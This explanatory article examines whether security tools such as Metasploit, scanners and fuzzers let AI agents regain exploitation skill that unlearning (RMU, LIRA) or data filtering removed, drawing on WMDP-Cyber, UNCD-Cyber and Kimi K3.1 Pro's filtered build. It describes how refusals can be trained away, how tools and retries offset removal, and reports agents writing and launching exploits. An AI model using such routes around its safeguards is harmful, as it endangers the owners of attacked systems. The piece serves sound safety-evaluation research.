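# Security tools as a substitute for exploitation skill removed from AI agents

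## What is exploitation skill, and what do security tools do for an agent?

Exploitation skill is the ability to turn a flaw in software into working access to the computer that runs it. An exploit is the code or sequence of actions that does this by making a system do something its owner did not allow. Language models learn a fair amount of this skill from the text and code in their training data. Some developers have begun to limit it through capability removal, which means either unlearning (changing a trained model's weights so that it loses a chosen ability) or data filtering (leaving the relevant material out of training).

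Suppose a developer has successfully removed a model's exploitation skill. A user requests an exploit for a flaw in a web server, and the model returns code that does nothing. The user then connects the same model to Metasploit, a free program that holds more than two thousand finished exploits, each with a description and a list of settings. Now the model only has to pick the right exploit, fill in the settings and notice whether the attempt worked. This takes little more than the ability to read and follow documentation, which no developer wants to remove. The remaining protection depends on how much of a break-in consists of writing the exploit, and how much of that work a program can take over. Substitution means that tools shrink the performance gap between a model with the skill and a model without it.

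Exploitation skill is different from knowing facts about flaws. A model can explain accurately what a buffer overflow is (a program accepts more data than it has room for, and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory) and still fail to write a working exploit against a real program. The security firm Forescout tested 50 commercial, open-source and underground models. All of them completed its vulnerability research tasks in 2026, but only half could produce a working exploit on their own, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*. A year earlier, 55% of models had failed basic vulnerability research and 93% had failed exploit development. Forescout sells security products and the figures are its own, but the gap between the two abilities was wide in both years. This gives developers some reason to hope that they can remove exploitation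 skill from a model and leave its knowledge of flaws in place.

### The stages of an intrusion

Penetration testers, whom organisations hire to attack their own systems, usually divide the work into four phases. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, list them as reconnaissance, enumeration, exploitation and post-exploitation. These roughly mean finding targets, identifying a flaw, gaining access and extending that access.

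Finding targets means learning which machines answer on a network and which programs and versions they run. This takes ordinary networking knowledge and some suspicion, since firewalls hide machines and a careful administrator can change the name and version that a server announces. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, published in 2008 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists little more for this stage than general knowledge of networks and the ability to run the tools and interpret their results.

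Identifying a flaw can be easy or very hard, depending on whether it is already known. A known vulnerability has been published, usually under a standard identifier called a CVE number. To find one, the attacker matches software versions to published entries, then judges whether the machine's configuration exposes the flaw. An unknown vulnerability, or zero-day, is one the software's maker has not yet heard of, so no list contains it. Finding it requires reading the code or probing the program's behaviour, with a good sense of where programmers make mistakes.

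Strictly speaking, exploitation skill belongs to the third stage, gaining access. The attacker must know which input triggers the flaw, what state the program is in afterwards, and how to turn the misbehaviour into control despite the protections in modern operating systems. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) makes the boundary between finding a flaw and exploiting it visible by splitting each of 40 tasks from capture-the-flag competitions into questions that an agent answers in order. In these competitions, contestants break into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a secret string. One task involved a login page whose source files revealed a password and whose check of one-time codes was faulty. In a sample run, GPT-4o found the password but could not name the file that contained the faulty check. The next question happened to name that file, and the model then worked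 out the fault and retrieved the secret. A single run is weak evidence about GPT-4o, but it shows that a little outside help can get an agent past a step it has just failed.

NIST notes that many successful exploits do not give testers the highest level of access, and that testers then return to discovery from their new position. To extend access, an attacker needs higher permissions, other people's passwords and routes to other machines. Getting these takes a working knowledge of operating systems and of how organisations connect their machines. NIST's minimum skills for penetration testing as a whole are much more demanding than those for scanning: extensive knowledge of networks and operating systems, advanced knowledge of vulnerabilities and exploits, and familiarity with ways of escaping detection.

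Writing exploits is thus a smaller part of an attack than newspaper accounts of hacking suggest. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, keeps a public catalogue of attacker behaviour called ATT&CK. The October 2026 edition sorts behaviour against enterprise systems into 15 goals, which it breaks into 227 techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Twelve of the goals are listed after initial access. Some of these, especially privilege escalation, may require another exploit, but collecting files and sending them out usually does not. Attacks also require judgement that isn't specific to any stage. Deng and colleagues describe human testers as first exploring widely, then following a promising path in depth, while continually deciding which paths to drop.

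### What each kind of tool supplies

Security tools help with this work by providing stored skill, stored knowledge, computational search, and feedback for trial and error. Most products combine these.

Scanners supply stored knowledge. A port scanner sends traffic to machines and lists the services that answer. A vulnerability scanner also compares those services with a database of known vulnerabilities. According to NIST, vulnerability scanners report some flaws that do not exist, miss some that do, and go out of date unless someone updates the database. They also treat each weakness in isolation, so several minor flaws that together let an attacker into a system still look minor. Their risk ratings follow fixed rules, so a scanner may flag a file server for sending passwords unencrypted even if the server is public and uses no passwords. NIST therefore wants a person with expertise in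 networks and operating systems to interpret the results. The scanner does not do this interpretation itself, though a language model may well do some of it today.

Public databases store knowledge about flaws, and some also store skill in the form of instructions or exploit code. The National Vulnerability Database in the United States describes flaws, while other collections add the instructions or code. The user must find the right entry, check that it fits the target's version and settings, and test any code, because nobody guarantees that it works. Testing has become more work. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Help Net Security, 2026), an account of findings by Google's threat analysts, reports that after the makers of the web language PHP patched two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online, and security staff had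 to check each one.

An exploit framework is the purest case of stored skill. A competent person has already written the exploit and tested it, and the user inherits the result. Rapid7's *Metasploit Framework*, the documentation from the company that owns the program, sorts its contents into modules by purpose:

- Exploit modules take advantage of one specific vulnerability to give access.
- Payload modules are the code that runs on the target after an exploit has succeeded, for instance to open a command line for the attacker.
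- Post-exploitation modules gather information or further access from a machine that the user has already entered.
- Auxiliary modules do supporting work, and include scanners and fuzzers.

A Metasploit user chooses a module and fills in a table of named settings. The start-up banner of an older version, 6.3.35, gives a count of 2,357 exploits. Contributors added 422 modules of all types in the two years before version 6.5, according to Rapid7's *Metasploit Framework 6.5 Released* (2026). A batch of 13 added in August 2026 included an exploit for raising one's permissions on a Linux machine, according to Rapid7's *Metasploit Wrap Up* (2026), so the stored skill covers part of the fourth stage as well as the third. The user still has to recognise that a target matches a module, and has nothing to choose from when the flaw is new or nobody has written a module for it.

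A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of malformed or half-random inputs and records the ones that make it crash. It can find unknown vulnerabilities, which no library contains, and the user doesn't need a theory of where the flaw lies. The user does have to choose the program, prepare it so that the fuzzer can run it quickly, supply sensible starting inputs, and afterwards sort the crashes, many of which are duplicates or harmless. A crash still has to be developed into an exploit, so fuzzing seldom finishes the job by itself. Password crackers also search by computation, trying candidates until one matches. NIST's minimum skills for using them are modest: some knowledge of how people compose passwords and how systems store them, and the ability to run the tool. The operator needs very little skill when computation can finish the job by itself.

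Debuggers provide feedback. A debugger runs a program step by step and displays its memory and internal state, so a person building an exploit can see exactly how the last attempt failed. It contains no knowledge of attacks. Programmers use it every day to fix ordinary bugs, so it is unlikely to be restricted. A debugger lets a user work by trial and error instead of planning ahead, but only if the user can read the display and use it to improve the next attempt.

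### The agent loop

These programs do nothing until someone operates them. An agent is a language model that operates them in a loop. The model issues an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses the next action. Zhang and colleagues describe one turn of this loop as three steps.

1. Act: (rₜ, aₜ) = Act(mₜ). From its memory m at time t the model produces a response r, which includes an action a, typically a command.
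2. Execute: (sₜ, oₜ) = Execute(sₜ₋₁, aₜ). The software runs the action in the environment s, and this yields a changed environment and an observation o, such as the text that a program prints.
3. Update: mₜ₊₁ = Update(mₜ, rₜ, oₜ). The response and the observation go into memory for the next turn.

All help, whether a scanner's list, a database entry or a debugger's display, reaches the model through the observation. The agent's memory limits how long the model can use that help. The Cybench agent's memory held the opening prompt and the last three responses and observations, so a password from ten turns earlier remained available only if the model kept copying it into its notes.

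*Forewarned is Forearmed* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attack agents, divides such an agent into model, perception, memory, planning and action. It classes the security knowledge that a model absorbed in training as long-term memory. Capability removal targets this knowledge, but a database or search engine can supply similar knowledge through the agent's observations when the agent needs it.

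An agent's toolchain is everything around the model: programs, databases, search, memory and the software that connects them. HexStrike AI, for example, is an open-source package that lets models such as Claude or GPT run about 150 security tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to other software. In iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks*, HexStrike's developer, Mohammad Osama, accepted a comparison with Metasploit but claimed that HexStrike, unlike that static collection, analyses a target and adapts its strategy. Nobody had independently verified this claim at the time. According to Rapid7, Metasploit also added support for the Model Context Protocol in the summer of 2026.

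Tools do not prevent all of an agent's failures. Deng and colleagues examined 200 failed runs by five penetration-testing agents. In 42% the cause was a capability gap, such as a missing tool, wrong syntax or missing knowledge. In the other 58% the agent had adequate tools and knowledge but lost track of earlier findings, committed too soon to one path or never stopped exploring. These agents ran on ordinary models with no skills removed. Removing exploitation skill would probably create more capability gaps for tools to fill, but the planning failures would presumably remain.

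### Lacking a skill and refusing to use it

A model that returns no exploit may be unable to write one, or it may have the skill and refuse. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but the skill stays in the weights, and rewording the request or training the model a little further can bring it out. Capability removal targets the skill itself, so if it succeeds, rewording the request won't produce an exploit. A test that only counts finished exploits can't distinguish the two cases, because both models score zero.

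Security tools affect refusal training and skill removal differently. A model with good refusal training can decline to launch a stored exploit just as it declines to write a new one, however large the exploit library is. A model that has lost the skill but has had no refusal training will launch whatever it finds in the library. Removing the skill doesn't make the model less willing to use exploits, so the available tools matter much more to skill removal than to refusal training. Developers can apply both safeguards.

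How long either safeguard lasts depends on who runs the model. A hosted model stays on its operator's servers, so the operator can filter requests, withhold tools, keep logs and close accounts. Even when users connect their own tools, each result has to pass through those servers to reach the model. But these controls can fail. Google's analysts described a botnet that used stolen credentials to make millions of requests to language models in about 24 hours before anyone revoked the credentials.

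An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer publishes. Users can run it on a private machine and train it further, and no operator sees their requests. Xu and colleagues expect some attackers to prefer such models because they leave no logs with a cloud provider. Their survey also cites Hackphyr, a small model that researchers fine-tuned on security data. It matched GPT-4 in network intrusion scenarios while running on a single graphics processor. Refusals are weak protection here because users can train them away. Capability removal is therefore the main safeguard a developer can build into the weights before release, but users can still give the model any tools they choose.

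Attackers can use commercial and local models together. Google's analysts found a framework called exploit_agent on an exposed server. Its operator had connected it to several leading commercial models and several local ones, so a refusal or a closed account at one provider would not by itself have stopped it.

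## How is offensive skill removed from a model, and what do the tests of removal show?

A developer can try to remove a model's exploitation skill before, during or after training. Before training, the developer can filter passages about attacks out of the data, usually with an automatic classifier. A developer who discovers a hazard later has to filter the data again and retrain the model, and a company that adapts another firm's finished model cannot filter the original training data at all.

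There is also some doubt about whether filtering can remove offensive skill. *Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (Lang, Guo et al., 2025) argues that retraining on a cleaned dataset cannot remove a capability, because harmful abilities often arise from a combination of signals spread across the training data. The paper does not test this claim, but it is plausible for exploitation. A model can learn how programs handle memory from ordinary C code and how they fail from ordinary bug reports, and a filter that looks for hacking tutorials would leave both in place.

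Gradient routing acts during the original training. It changes how the network learns from text on a chosen subject, such as bioweapons, while the rest of the training proceeds as usual (Easley and Farquhar, 2025, *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*).

Unlearning starts from a finished model, so it costs much less than a new training run. The provider of a hosted model can apply it just before putting the model online, even if customers have already fine-tuned that model. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) suggest in *The WMDP Benchmark* that providers could give ordinary users the unlearned version and keep the original for security professionals whose identity they have checked.

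### RMU

Li and colleagues also introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), a paper on a rival method, still lists RMU among the most widely used unlearning methods. Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. The activation encodes what the model has computed so far. RMU corrupts the activations for hazardous text and is meant to leave those for ordinary text unchanged.

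The developer makes a frozen copy of the model for comparison, picks one layer, and trains the model to reduce this total:

Forget loss = average over tokens t in hazardous text of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

Retain loss = average over tokens t in ordinary text of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

Total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

- h(t) is the activation for token t at the chosen layer of the model in training, and h₀(t) is the activation for the same token in the frozen copy.
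- u is a vector of length one that the developer draws at random and then keeps fixed.
- c is a number that sets how far along u the target lies.
- ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two activations.
- α sets how heavily drift on ordinary text counts against forgetting.

Each average runs over the tokens of a passage and then over the passages. The forget loss is smallest when the activations for every token of hazardous text equal the same meaningless vector, c·u. The retain loss starts at zero, because the two models are identical, and grows as the activations for ordinary text drift from their original values. For Zephyr-7B, a small open model, Li and colleagues used the seventh layer, with c at 6.5 and α at 1,200. They changed only the weights of that layer and the two before it.

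A random direction works because the effect depends mainly on the size of the activations. An earlier version of the method steered activations towards those of a novice in the subject, but Li and colleagues found that the direction hardly mattered. Later layers cannot properly process activations that are much larger than usual, so the model cannot read or write hazardous text coherently.

Later work has mostly tried to make this less crude. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for treating all dimensions of the activation alike, and changes only those that matter most for the hazardous text. The new target is still a random vector of plus and minus ones, so the main difference seems to be the selection of dimensions. The method in *Forget What Comes Next* removes only the part of the representation that helps the model predict the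 next token, whereas RMU collapses the whole representation to one point.

The choice of text for the two losses matters as much as the formula. For the cybersecurity forget set, Li and colleagues searched the code-sharing site GitHub for terms related to attacks. Another language model then rated each passage from 0 to 10, and they kept those rated 9 or higher. They told it to give high ratings only to passages with enough detail to carry out an attack, and low ratings to textbooks or licences that merely touch on the subject. For ordinary text they used Wikipedia articles. They had also collected passages on general computing, but RMU worked better when the two sets had little in common, because training on similar text tended to restore what the model was supposed to forget. The scores below show a drawback of this choice.

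### WMDP-Cyber

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its cybersecurity part, WMDP-Cyber, has 1,987 four-option questions. Academics and technical consultants first described how a model might help an attacker at each stage of an attack, then wrote questions that such an attacker would run into. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

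Publishing a list of truly dangerous facts would help attackers, so the questions instead cover knowledge that leads up to those facts, is closely related to them or is a component of them. To test whether this substitute works, Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to release. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these as on the published biology questions, both before and after unlearning. Li and colleagues did not run this check for cybersecurity.

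The largest block, 1,242 questions, is about finding flaws and preparing exploits. They test whether a model can read source code and machine code, analyze network packets and identify what common security programs are for. A few ask for very simple exploits. Li and colleagues weighted this stage heavily because an exploit for a valuable target can take an expert years to write but is easy to reuse once it is in a framework.

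Only 272 questions fall under exploitation, and these involve frameworks such as Metasploit. A model can therefore lose points in this category by forgetting how to operate a program, which the program's documentation explains. Another 182 questions cover tools used after a break-in. For an agent that has the tools and their manuals, this knowledge is the easiest to do without.

Li and colleagues ran RMU on three open models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after. MMLU is a broad exam of school and university subjects, including a section on ordinary computer security.

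| Model | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU, all subjects | MMLU, computer security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 65.0 → 45.0 |
| Yi-34B | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

These were good results at the time. Three older unlearning methods left Zephyr-7B with 35.0% to 39.5% on WMDP-Cyber and did far more damage to its general knowledge. But the table is now out of date. The models are from 2023, and they had little of this knowledge to begin with, though RMU removed most of it. Guessing gives 25%, so under the usual correction for guessing, Zephyr-7B's starting score of 44% means that it knew about a quarter of the answers, or (0.44 − 0.25) / 0.75. Even GPT-4, with 55.3%, knew only about 40%.

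The last column is more worrying, because all three models lost more points on ordinary computer security than on the hazardous questions. The comparison is a little unfair, since the models started with higher scores on the easier exam, but Yi-34B dropped from 84% to 46% on material that any system administrator should know. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to their use of Wikipedia as the ordinary text, which gave RMU no examples of harmless security knowledge to preserve.

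A model might also score low because it fails to express knowledge it has. To test for this, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the answers from the unlearned models' activations. It did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for a prompt that would elicit the knowledge also failed on the unlearned Yi-34B after 2,500 steps, but succeeded on the original model in fewer than 50. They tried this search on only one question each from biology and cybersecurity. They concede that RMU, which alters only three layers, may hide knowledge more than erase it. Fine-tuning can bring unlearned knowledge back, so they do not claim that RMU protects a model whose weights are public.

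### The lowest sensible score

A score of 25%, the rate for pure guessing, is the right target for a model that has lost all its hazardous knowledge only if every question tests such knowledge. Some questions in WMDP-Cyber plainly do not. One is about the command for changing a file's permissions, and another is about the program for compressing files. *Forget What Comes Next* still uses 25% as its target for WMDP.

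Easley and Farquhar had a sample of 128 questions rated by hand and found that 20 tested nothing dangerous. An ideal unlearned model would guess on the other 108 and answer these 20 as well as before. The model in their experiments, Google's Gemma 2 9B, started with 58% on the whole test. If it also gets 58% on the harmless questions, the lowest sensible score is

(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128 = 38.6 / 128 ≈ 0.30

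They consider 58% a cautious figure, since the harmless questions tend to be basic and Gemma answered all three of their published examples correctly. If Gemma gets every harmless question right, the result is (27 + 20) / 128, or about 37%, so its sensible floor lies somewhere between 30% and 37%. Because the 20 harmless questions come from a sample of 128, the true share in the full test could easily be anywhere from 10% to 23%, which by itself moves the lower figure between about 28% and 33%. The ratings are also a matter of judgement, since a command for file permissions is useful to attackers too.

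For the 2024 results, the same formula gives a floor of 28.0% for Zephyr-7B, which started at 44%, and 28.9% for Yi-34B. RMU brought the two models to 28.2% and 29.0%. On the cautious assumption that the harmless questions were no easier than the rest, RMU removed almost exactly what it should have. If they were easier, the floor is higher, and RMU must have removed some harmless knowledge as well. The large losses on ordinary computer security suggest that it did. A method that reached 25% would look perfect on the leaderboard but would almost certainly have destroyed knowledge that nobody wanted to remove.

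Easley and Farquhar's own method, LIRA, works on how a model represents its instructions. For unlearning, they train a classifier to tell requests for hazardous knowledge from ordinary ones using the model's activations, then train the model until the classifier can no longer distinguish them, and repeat. In 2025 this lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on WMDP-Cyber from 58% to 37%, with no loss on MMLU. They call this optimal forgetting, which is accurate if the model still answers all of the benchmark's harmless questions correctly. If it answers only 58% of those correctly, a total of 37% implies about 33% on the hazardous questions, and some knowledge has survived. The total score is consistent with both cases. They also warn that the model may still contain the dangerous knowledge in a form it cannot express.

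Two tests of removal on the same subject ranked RMU and LIRA differently. RMU lowered the same model's multiple-choice score about three points more than LIRA did. For free-form answers, Easley and Farquhar measured how improbable the correct written answer had become to the model, and LIRA had a much larger effect than RMU. RMU's version of the model also tended to produce strings of nonsense.

### What an average conceals

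An attack draws on several kinds of knowledge, and a single percentage score does not show which of them a model has lost. Lang and colleagues built the UNCD-Cyber benchmark to find out. GPT-4o wrote about 34,000 questions on concepts from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, and seven doctoral students in computer science checked the questions. The 26,000 easier questions each cover one technique, while the 8,000 harder ones describe a scenario and involve about two techniques on average.

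The scoring comes from education research, where teachers want to know which topics a pupil has mastered as well as the overall mark. Each question has a list of the concepts it requires. A statistical model then uses the pattern of right and wrong answers and the difficulty of the questions to estimate how well the pupil knows each concept. Here, the pupils are the language models at various points during unlearning.

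Lang and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to two open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. One method trains a model to do worse on hazardous text and better on ordinary text. After this training, Llama-3-8B kept a fair command of "collection", ATT&CK's name for gathering data from a machine after a break-in, even though its score fell from 61.96% to 16.81%, a drop that looks like complete success. Another method left the score at 50.10% and hardly reduced the model's knowledge of reconnaissance. Two others had nearly the same average score, 56.27% and 57.39%, but one mainly removed knowledge of how attackers acquire resources, while the other caused smaller losses across several concepts.

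The score of 16.81% is suspicious for another reason. Random guessing would also score about 25% on these questions, and a model that had merely forgotten the answers would land near that. Over thousands of questions, a score so far below chance cannot be bad luck. The model may have failed to give valid answers, or training may have taught it to avoid the right ones, in which case it must still have some idea of which they are. Its fluency had fallen, but it kept nearly all of its general knowledge, so it was not simply broken.

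Across the unlearned models, however, the plain average and the average mastery of concepts correlated at 0.93, so the plain average is a good guide to how much a model has lost overall, though a poor guide to which concepts it lost. RMU, which was so effective on WMDP-Cyber, lowered Llama-3-8B's score on this benchmark only from 61.96% to 58.68%. Part of the reason may be that the forget text here came from reports on real attacks and had little in common with the GitHub passages that Li and colleagues used. Still, a method's success on one test is weak evidence of its success on another.

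For an agent with tools, which skills a model has lost matters more than how much it has lost in total. If unlearning removes a model's knowledge of gaining access but leaves its knowledge of reconnaissance and data collection, a library of finished exploits replaces much of what was lost. An equal loss spread across every stage of an attack would be harder to make up, because the agent would need several kinds of tool and enough judgement to use them all.

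Lang and colleagues also built UNCD-Agent, a program that automates unlearning and does not carry out attacks. It finds the concepts a model still knows and has GPT-4o generate more text for the model to forget. They targeted privilege escalation in Llama-3-8B and initial access in Mistral-7B. Mastery of both fell, and the models' other abilities declined slightly.

### From answering questions to breaking in

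A multiple-choice question gives the model one attempt and no feedback. Exploitation takes many steps, and each step produces an error message, a crash or a new prompt that the attacker can use. Forescout's figures already suggest that knowledge of flaws and the ability to exploit them do not always go together. Li and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they point out that a model with a high score may be harmless, because it may lack the reasoning to combine its knowledge into a working sequence of steps.

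Li and colleagues infer that a model with a low score on WMDP-Cyber probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help an attacker. This is reasonable for a model without tools, especially since the test is made a little easier by listing the correct answer among four options, which an attacker would not have. The inference is weaker when a scanner and an exploit framework can supply that knowledge. The model then needs to recognise useful output and act on it, and no WMDP-Cyber question tests whether it can do this over a series of attempts.

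A hypothetical example shows how much feedback could matter. Suppose a break-in takes ten steps, and a model has a 50% chance of completing each step on any one attempt. With one attempt per step, it completes all ten in about one run in a thousand. If it can see that a step has failed and try up to five times, it succeeds in 73% of runs. If unlearning then halves its chance on each attempt to 25%, success with up to five attempts per step falls to 7%, and the removal appears very effective. With up to twenty attempts per step, success rises to 97%.

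The arithmetic assumes that attempts are independent and that failures have no consequences, and both assumptions favour the attacker. A failed exploit can crash the target or alert its owner, and a model that can't tell why a step failed may make the same mistake twenty times. In those cases, a modest loss of knowledge could cripple an agent, and the question tests would understate the effect of unlearning. So a drop of 20 points on WMDP-Cyber could correspond to almost any change in what an agent can do.

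RMU disrupts a model whenever a passage resembles the forget text, and much of what an agent reads during an attack will resemble it, including exploit descriptions and the output of security tools. An RMU model might therefore be disrupted by material that should help it, while the same material would only be unfamiliar to a model trained on filtered data. That would make RMU harder to offset with tools than filtering, but it would also impair the model for defenders, who read the same output every day.

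None of the three teams ran an unlearned model as an agent against test systems, though doing so would settle much of this. Li and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, probes and a few prompts. Easley and Farquhar added free-form answers. The scenarios in Lang and colleagues' harder set come closest to real work, but they still end when the model picks an option.

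## Has anyone measured whether tools give a removed skill back?

Nobody seems to have published a complete measurement of whether tools restore exploitation skill. The unlearning studies scored models without tools. The one developer that has compared a model with and without its hacking data scored both versions as agents. These results can't be directly combined because they come from different models and tests. The experiment that would settle the question is simple, though, and provides a useful standard for judging existing results.

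### Four scores from one model

A developer takes one model in two versions, one with exploitation skill and one without it. Each version attempts the same tasks twice, once without tools and once with them. This produces four scores:

- I₀: skill intact, no tools
- R₀: skill removed, no tools
- I₁: skill intact, with tools
- R₁: skill removed, with tools

The skill gains a model I₀ − R₀ points without tools and I₁ − R₁ points with them. If adding tools shrinks this gain, the tools substitute for the skill. If adding tools increases it, they complement the skill, meaning that the skilled model gets more out of the same tools. If the gain stays the same, the contributions of skill and tools add up.

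Here is an invented example, in which the scores are percentages of tasks solved.

| | No tools | With tools | Gain from tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill intact | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Skill removed | 10 | 70 | 60 |
| Gap | 30 | 10 | |

Adding tools narrows the gap from 30 points to 10, so the tools make up for two thirds of the disadvantage. Tools add 40 points for the model that still has the skill and 60 for the model without it, and the difference, 40 − 60 = −20, equals the change in the gap, 10 − 30. The two are always equal, because both come to I₁ − R₁ − I₀ + R₀. So if tools substitute for the skill, they help the model without it more than the model that still has it.

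"Giving the skill back" can mean two things, as the example shows. With tools, the model without the skill reaches 70, far above the 40 that the intact model reaches alone. If the developer wanted removal to keep the model below its old level of danger, removal has failed. But the intact model reaches 80 with tools, so an attacker who has them would still prefer it. That 10-point gap matters most to a developer deciding whether removal is worthwhile, since real attackers have tools.

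The total gain can also be divided between skill and tools. A model with neither scores 10 and a model with both scores 80, a gain of 70 points. If the skill comes first, it adds 30 points and the tools then add 40. If the tools come first, they add 60 and the skill then adds only 10. Averaging over both orders credits 20 points to the skill and 50 to the tools. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value, and its shares always add up to the total gain.

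The average can hide whether tools replace the skill. Suppose another invented model scores 10 with neither, 30 with the skill alone, 60 with the tools alone and 80 with both. The split is again 20 points for the skill and 50 for the tools, but here the skill adds 20 points with or without tools. The tools therefore replace none of it, and removing the skill lowers a well-equipped attacker's score by twice as much as in the table above. Anyone who publishes the split should also publish the four scores.

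The comparison is only fair if both versions of the model get the same number of attempts, the same computing budget and the same connecting software. If "no tools" means that a model cannot run anything, it has to write its exploit without testing it and will nearly always fail, whatever it knows. A more informative baseline gives both versions a plain command line and a copy of the target program. The tool condition then adds a debugger, a fuzzer, an exploit library or a search engine, preferably one at a time, to show which kind of tool makes up for the removed skill.

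### How an easy test imitates substitution

No model can score above 100%, so a tool that brings both versions close to 100% will also bring them close to each other, even if it replaces none of the removed skill.

This is easier to see with odds, the number of successes per failure. Suppose, in another invented example, that a model without the skill solves 20% of the tasks (one success to four failures) and the intact model solves 50% (one to one). The skill multiplies the odds of success by four. Now suppose that tools multiply the odds of either version by 99. The intact model then has 99 successes to one failure, or 99%, and the other has 99 successes to four failures, or about 96%. The skill still multiplies the odds by four, and the model without it still fails almost four times as often. But the gap in success rates has shrunk from 30 points to 3, which could be mistaken for almost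 complete substitution, because too few of the tasks are still hard enough to separate the two versions.

The example in the table passes this check. In that example, the skill multiplies the odds by 6 without tools but by only 1.7 with them, so the tools replace part of the skill.

The same thing happens with real scores outside security. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report, includes a table comparing rival models with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in October 2026. In one test, BenchCAD, a model writes code to reconstruct a three-dimensional object from pictures. Without tools, K3.1 Pro scored 72.8 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 41.2. With tools they scored 92.7 and 81.6, so the gap fell from 31.6 points to 11.1. But if the scores are treated as success rates, K3.1 Pro's advantage in odds fell only from a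 factor of 3.8 to a factor of 2.9, so much of the apparent substitution comes from the ceiling on scores.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the gap between the same two models was wider with tools. K3.1 Pro led by 8.5 points without tools (51.1 against 42.6) and by 11.2 with them (70.0 against 58.8). These are two different models, so the figures don't measure the effect of removing a skill. They do show that tools can affect the gap between the same models differently on different tests.

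A test that is too hard causes the opposite error. If both versions score close to zero without tools, there is hardly any gap for tools to close, and any gap that appears once they have tools looks like complementarity. Exploit-writing tests are prone to this. A good experiment would use tasks on which all four scores fall somewhere in the middle, and would check that no agent found the answer online.

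### Two builds of one model

Three results from 2026 are relevant to this question. Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with a version that had kept its hacking data. Anthropic tried to lower the hacking ability of Claude Opus 4.7 during training. In *NetAgent*, Fu, Song and Gao (2026) removed attack knowledge from an agent that defends networks. The table shows which of the four scores each result includes, with one of the earlier unlearning results for comparison.

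| | Intact, no tools | Removed, no tools | Intact, with tools | Removed, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B after RMU, multiple-choice questions | 44.0 | 28.2 | | |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, writing exploits | | | 90.5 | 81.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, triggering known flaws | | | 73.8 (previous model) | 73.1 |
| NetAgent, detecting web attacks | 68.9 or more | 31.1 or less | 99.95 | 94.56 |

Only NetAgent has something in every column, and what it lost was a store of knowledge outside the model.

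Kimi K3.1 Pro comes closest to the experiment. Moonshot made it by further training Kimi K3, its earlier open-weight model. Its launch post, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, presents it mainly as an advance in coding, 3D modelling and financial research. Maier's (2026) newsletter summary of that post, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot saw the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rise steadily during this training and found two causes. One was security material in the mid-training data, the more selected text and code that a model learns from between general pre-training and final tuning. The other was security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Maier concludes that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose, although rewarding it for security tasks is fairly close to doing so.

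For the open-weight release, Moonshot removed the security material at both stages and kept the general coding tasks. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, makes the change sound larger than it was.

Moonshot measured the effect on its in-house test, xdev-bench-hard. According to kv.by's Russian-language news report *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the tasks use recently disclosed flaws in the Linux kernel, Node.js (which runs JavaScript on servers) and JavaScriptCore (the engine behind Apple's Safari browser). The agent receives the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and must run code of its choice on the target with the usual protections switched on. The test measures exploitation skill in the strict sense, because the hint and source code make the flaw much easier to find.

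The build that kept the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the filtered build, which Moonshot released, solved 81.0%. Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19.0%, but it lowered the score by fewer than 10 points. Further training had raised the score by 57 points from the older K3's 33.3%.

Even that difference rests on very few tasks. The published scores on this test are 33.3, 57.1, 81.0, 85.7 and 90.5, which are the percentages for 7, 12, 17, 18 and 19 successes out of 21. A test with 42 or 63 tasks could produce them too, but only by coincidence. If there were 21 tasks, the filtered build solved two fewer than the unfiltered one, and the two builds had six failures between them. Chance alone would split six failures unevenly between two equally able builds about two times in three, so the test can't show that filtering had any effect. Filtering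 probably had some effect, given what Moonshot removed, but its size is very uncertain.

Allowing three attempts also brings the scores closer together, as retries did in the invented ten-step break-in. If the attempts were again independent and every task equally hard, 81.0% within three attempts would mean about 42% on one attempt, and 90.5% would mean about 54%. With ten attempts, both builds would solve more than 99% of the tasks. Real tasks differ in difficulty, and a few are probably unsolvable for both builds in any number of attempts. Still, the measured value of removal depends partly on how many attempts the tester allows, and an attacker may make more.

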